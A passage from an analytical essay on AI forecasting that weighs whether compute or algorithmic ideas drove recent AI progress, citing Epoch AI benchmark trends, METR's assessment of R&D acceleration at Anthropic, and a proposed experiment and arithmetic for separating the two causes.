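Accurate predictions from a compute-based model do not show that compute caused the progress, because compute, spending, data and research staff all grew quickly in the years these forecasts cover. A forecaster who believed that any one of them drove progress would have correctly predicted continued improvement, as would someone who knew nothing about the causes and fitted a straight line to progress over time.

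Alexander counts it in Cotra's favour that researchers could measure algorithmic improvements in effective compute. But they can do this after almost any improvement, whatever caused it, unless the older method could never have reached the same result.

The causes of the 2024 speed-up are hard to separate. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Within the same few months, developers gave models more compute for each answer, used much more reinforcement learning and trained them to reason at length. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of work. If so, part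 of the speed-up came from what developers chose to train on, not only from how much compute they used.

OpenAI's three-year pause in pretraining progress does not show whether compute or ideas drove its gains, either. Its finished models improved faster than before, so progress evidently did not depend on pretraining scale alone. But the company was also using more compute for reinforcement learning and for answering questions.

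Anthropic's roughly twofold speed-up may be a better case. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3 times and thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI systems doing research. Davidson adds that compute growth had not sped up, which makes the acceleration hard to explain if compute alone set the pace.

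There are three reasons for caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Nostalgebraist thinks a late start on large-scale reinforcement learning could explain the same jump. Finally, AI systems that do research run on chips, so their labour uses compute. A company that moves chips from training to running these systems gains research labour without gaining compute, which makes the two inputs harder to tell apart.

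A company could better separate the effects of compute from those of ideas and data by training models with its 2023 methods and 2026 amounts of compute, and others with its 2026 methods and 2023 amounts. Compute would account for most of the progress if the old methods came close to today's models, while ideas and data would if the new methods came close at the old scale. Patel and Han ran a small version of this kind of test for models and data, but only the leading companies could run it at full scale. Even a full-scale test would not show whether researchers had needed the extra compute to find the new methods.

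To tell whether better algorithms come from experiments that use compute or from researchers' time and insight, forecasters would have to see compute growth slow while research continued. Suppose physical compute has been growing 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and compute growth then drops to 1.9-fold, half as many orders of magnitude a year. If better algorithms come only from experiments, algorithmic progress should slow in proportion, to about 1.7-fold a year, and effective compute would grow 3.3-fold. If they come from researchers' time and insight, efficiency should keep growing threefold, and effective compute would grow 5.7-fold. Both explanations fit the years of fast growth equally well, but after four years of slower growth, their predictions of effective compute would differ by a factor of nine.
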